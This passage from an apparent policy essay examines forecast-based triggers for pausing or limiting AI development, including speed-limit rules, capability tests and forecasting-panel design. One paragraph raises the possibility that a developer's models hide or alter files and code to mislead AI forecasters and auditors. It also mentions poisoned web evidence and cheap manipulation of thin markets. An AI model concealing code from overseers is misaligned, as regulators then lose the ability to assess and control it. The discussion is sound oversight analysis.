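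AI forecasters may have no useful market price to copy when they estimate whether a secret model will cause a disaster. Without a price, specialised systems that do their own research may do much better than the baseline models, but they have not had the same paired test. Abaluck also wants the AI forecasters to consider prices from public markets, and suggests that developers run internal markets. If the forecasters rely heavily on those prices, someone could shift the official risk estimate by spending a few hundred dollars in a thin market.

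Abaluck's trigger also consists entirely of conditional forecasts, which differ from the questions AI forecasters have become good at. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, says that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested it about a year earlier. Experts at the institute expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still behind top superforecasters. Abaluck agrees that conditional forecasts can show that some action is necessary without showing which action would work.

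AI forecasters, like human ones, have also underestimated AI progress. Alexander reports that in summer 2026 top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year, and that AI solved one within months. A pause or restriction triggered by forecasts with the same bias would tend to come too late.

A good Brier score is also weak evidence of accuracy near a 0.4% threshold. A forecaster that said 2% whenever the true chance was 0.4% would trigger the pause every time, but its expected score would worsen by less than 0.0003, about a sixtieth of the gap that once separated AI from superforecasters.

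The systems could also make errors because of the material they read. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) warns that a forecaster searching the open web may rely on fabricated evidence, and that one with broad permissions can turn a bad forecast into an unnecessary alert or order. Abaluck's systems would output only probabilities and sealed explanations for the regulator, which limits the risk of unnecessary alerts or orders. They could still be misled, because a developer or one of its models could hide or alter files. Abaluck proposes audits, heavy penalties for concealment and keeping developers from knowing which AI models are judging them, but he doubts that regulators could entirely prevent models from hiding code.

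### A speed limit instead of a stop

Regulators could also use forecasts to control how fast a developer expands. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a company that can learn about a technology's dangers by scaling it up or by waiting. Scaling up is irreversible in the model, so it may spread something harmful, while waiting delays the benefits. The company may know more than the regulator, and it cares less about harm to other people or gains more from success.

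In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, a regulator sets a maximum scale for the technology in each period and adjusts later limits as evidence comes in. It chooses the limits it would follow if it controlled the technology itself. They prove that this gives society the best guaranteed result, whatever the company privately learns and however much its interests diverge from society's within the model.

The cost-loss example helps explain why. Society wanted a pause at a risk of 0.4%, but the developer would not choose one until the risk reached 8%. If a developer like that expands more slowly than the limit allows, it has probably seen a danger that would worry society even more, so the regulator has no reason to push it to go faster. But its wish to go faster than the limit is only weak evidence that doing so is safe.

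Koh and Sanguanmoo also show that, when there are finitely many possible scales, only this policy both achieves the best guarantee and never gives the regulator a reason to abandon it later. This is an advantage over a promised pause that becomes tempting to cancel once its drawbacks are clear.

The regulator still needs a probability of harm to set the limit, and Koh and Sanguanmoo do not estimate where limits on AI should be. The regulator in their model interprets its evidence correctly, but a real one relying on a biased panel would set the wrong limit. If the limit changes gradually with the forecast, a small error changes the pace of expansion only a little, whereas under a pause rule it could determine whether the project stops. Developers can also withdraw some AI services after release, which is not possible for the technology in the model, so an early mistake is less harmful than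 it would be in the model.

### Waiting for a demonstrated ability

Many developers' policies require stronger safeguards when a model shows a dangerous ability in tests. Using tests avoids several problems with forecasts. Outsiders with access to the model can repeat a test, and a test score doesn't fall when people expect a pause, as a forecast of harm can. Developers can also apply these policies without deciding whether a risk is 0.3% or 0.5%.

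Abaluck objects that a demonstrated ability may be a poor guide to danger, or may appear only after a model has become dangerous in ways nobody measured. The warning may also come too late to build safeguards before the model is ready for release.

The record so far doesn't clearly favour either forecasts or capability tests as triggers. A trigger based on the forecasts in the Forecasting Research Institute's biosecurity study would have come years after AI matched top virologists on a laboratory test. But Anthropic had to rely on its staff's judgement once Claude Opus 4.6 did well on most of the company's tests of research ability.

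A developer can gain time by setting its trigger at a test score below the level at which the ability becomes dangerous. It still has to forecast how long a model will take to get from that score to the dangerous level, but it can make the forecast less important. As in Nepal's flood scheme, an early forecast could start preparations and more frequent testing, while a halt would require a test result. This still fails if nobody has a test for the ability or if a single training run takes a model past both levels.

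### What safeguards can add

A rule could require a minimum number of participants, so that one person has less influence. When Rasooly and Rozzi randomly changed prices on Manifold, traders undid more of the change in markets with more traders. But more forecasters don't always help. In Metaculus's spring tournament, the best single AI system scored 4.5 points below the professionals, and teams of two to ten systems scored about two points below. Much larger teams did worse because they included weaker systems. The minimum should therefore apply to independent sources of evidence as well as to people.

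The rule also needs to cover cases where too few people take part. If no action follows in those cases, employees who oppose a pause can block it by not answering. Requiring a small check instead would remove that incentive, but it would also lead to more unnecessary checks on secret models that only a few people have seen.

Publishing the spread of answers takes little work and lets outsiders see whether the result depends on the method of averaging. It doesn't make the forecasts more accurate, and in a small group, colleagues may be able to guess who gave the highest answer. The rule can also use the spread, for example by requiring a check when at least a quarter of the panel is above the threshold. Two of the five people on the split panel gave answers above 0.4%, so this rule would have required a check even though the median was 0.3%.

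Anonymity would protect that person, but the evidence for this is indirect. METR thought Anthropic's employees might feel more pressure to reassure the company in a conversation than on a form. At Google, much of the staff's optimism seems to have been sincere, and anonymity would not have removed it. If answers are fully anonymous, the organiser also can't clear up misunderstandings or track anyone's accuracy unless an outside body keeps the names. Anonymity also makes it easier to answer dishonestly, but using the median limits the damage. In the earlier example of a ten-member panel, a single answer of 0% could no longer prevent the pause.

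Outside forecasters can make errors that are independent of those made by a company's own staff, and the earlier arithmetic suggests that this helps more than adding many more colleagues. METR's review also shows that outsiders can find faults in a company's survey. Alexander says a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. That price is negligible next to a $2 billion pause, but weeks are too long in an emergency. The larger drawback is having to give outsiders confidential information, since without it they may be forecasting from results that are months old.

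The evidence is strongest for regularly scoring forecasters on short-term questions. Google's traders became less biased as they gained experience, and weighting experts by their record beat a plain average in most of Cooke and colleagues' tests. Scoring takes time because somebody has to write and settle hundreds of questions, and it can't show whose estimate of a catastrophe is right, as the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament found.

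Setting separate thresholds for pausing and resuming stops a developer from switching back and forth as the forecast fluctuates. Suppose the true risk is always 0.3% and each month's forecast is typically too high or too low by a factor of 1.5, with errors independent from month to month. The table compares a single threshold with a rule that pauses above 0.4% and resumes only below 0.2%.

| Rule | Switches per year | Share of time paused |
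|---|---|---|
| Pause above 0.4%, resume below 0.4% | 4.4 | 24% |
| Pause above 0.4%, resume below 0.2% | 2.3 | 60% |

The second rule halves the switching but keeps the developer paused most of the time, even though the true risk never justifies a pause. Averaging the forecasts over four months would reduce the chance of a false crossing from 24% to about 8%, but would delay the response to a sudden danger. Neither method corrects a forecast that is too low every month.

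A rule could also let forecasts tighten restrictions but never relax them, so that removing a restriction would require test results or an outside review. This would stop a developer from using a cheap trade or a few reassuring answers to remove an existing restriction. Someone could still keep a forecast low to prevent a new restriction, and a company could still push a thin market up to get a competitor restricted.

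False alarms would also accumulate. With ten new models a year, the alarm in the earlier example would go off for about one safe model a year, and each false alarm would add a restriction that no later forecast could remove. An expiry date would limit the buildup, much as CERF's agreements initially last two years. But if restrictions lapse automatically, a developer can wait for them to end, so somebody would have to review the evidence before each one expires.
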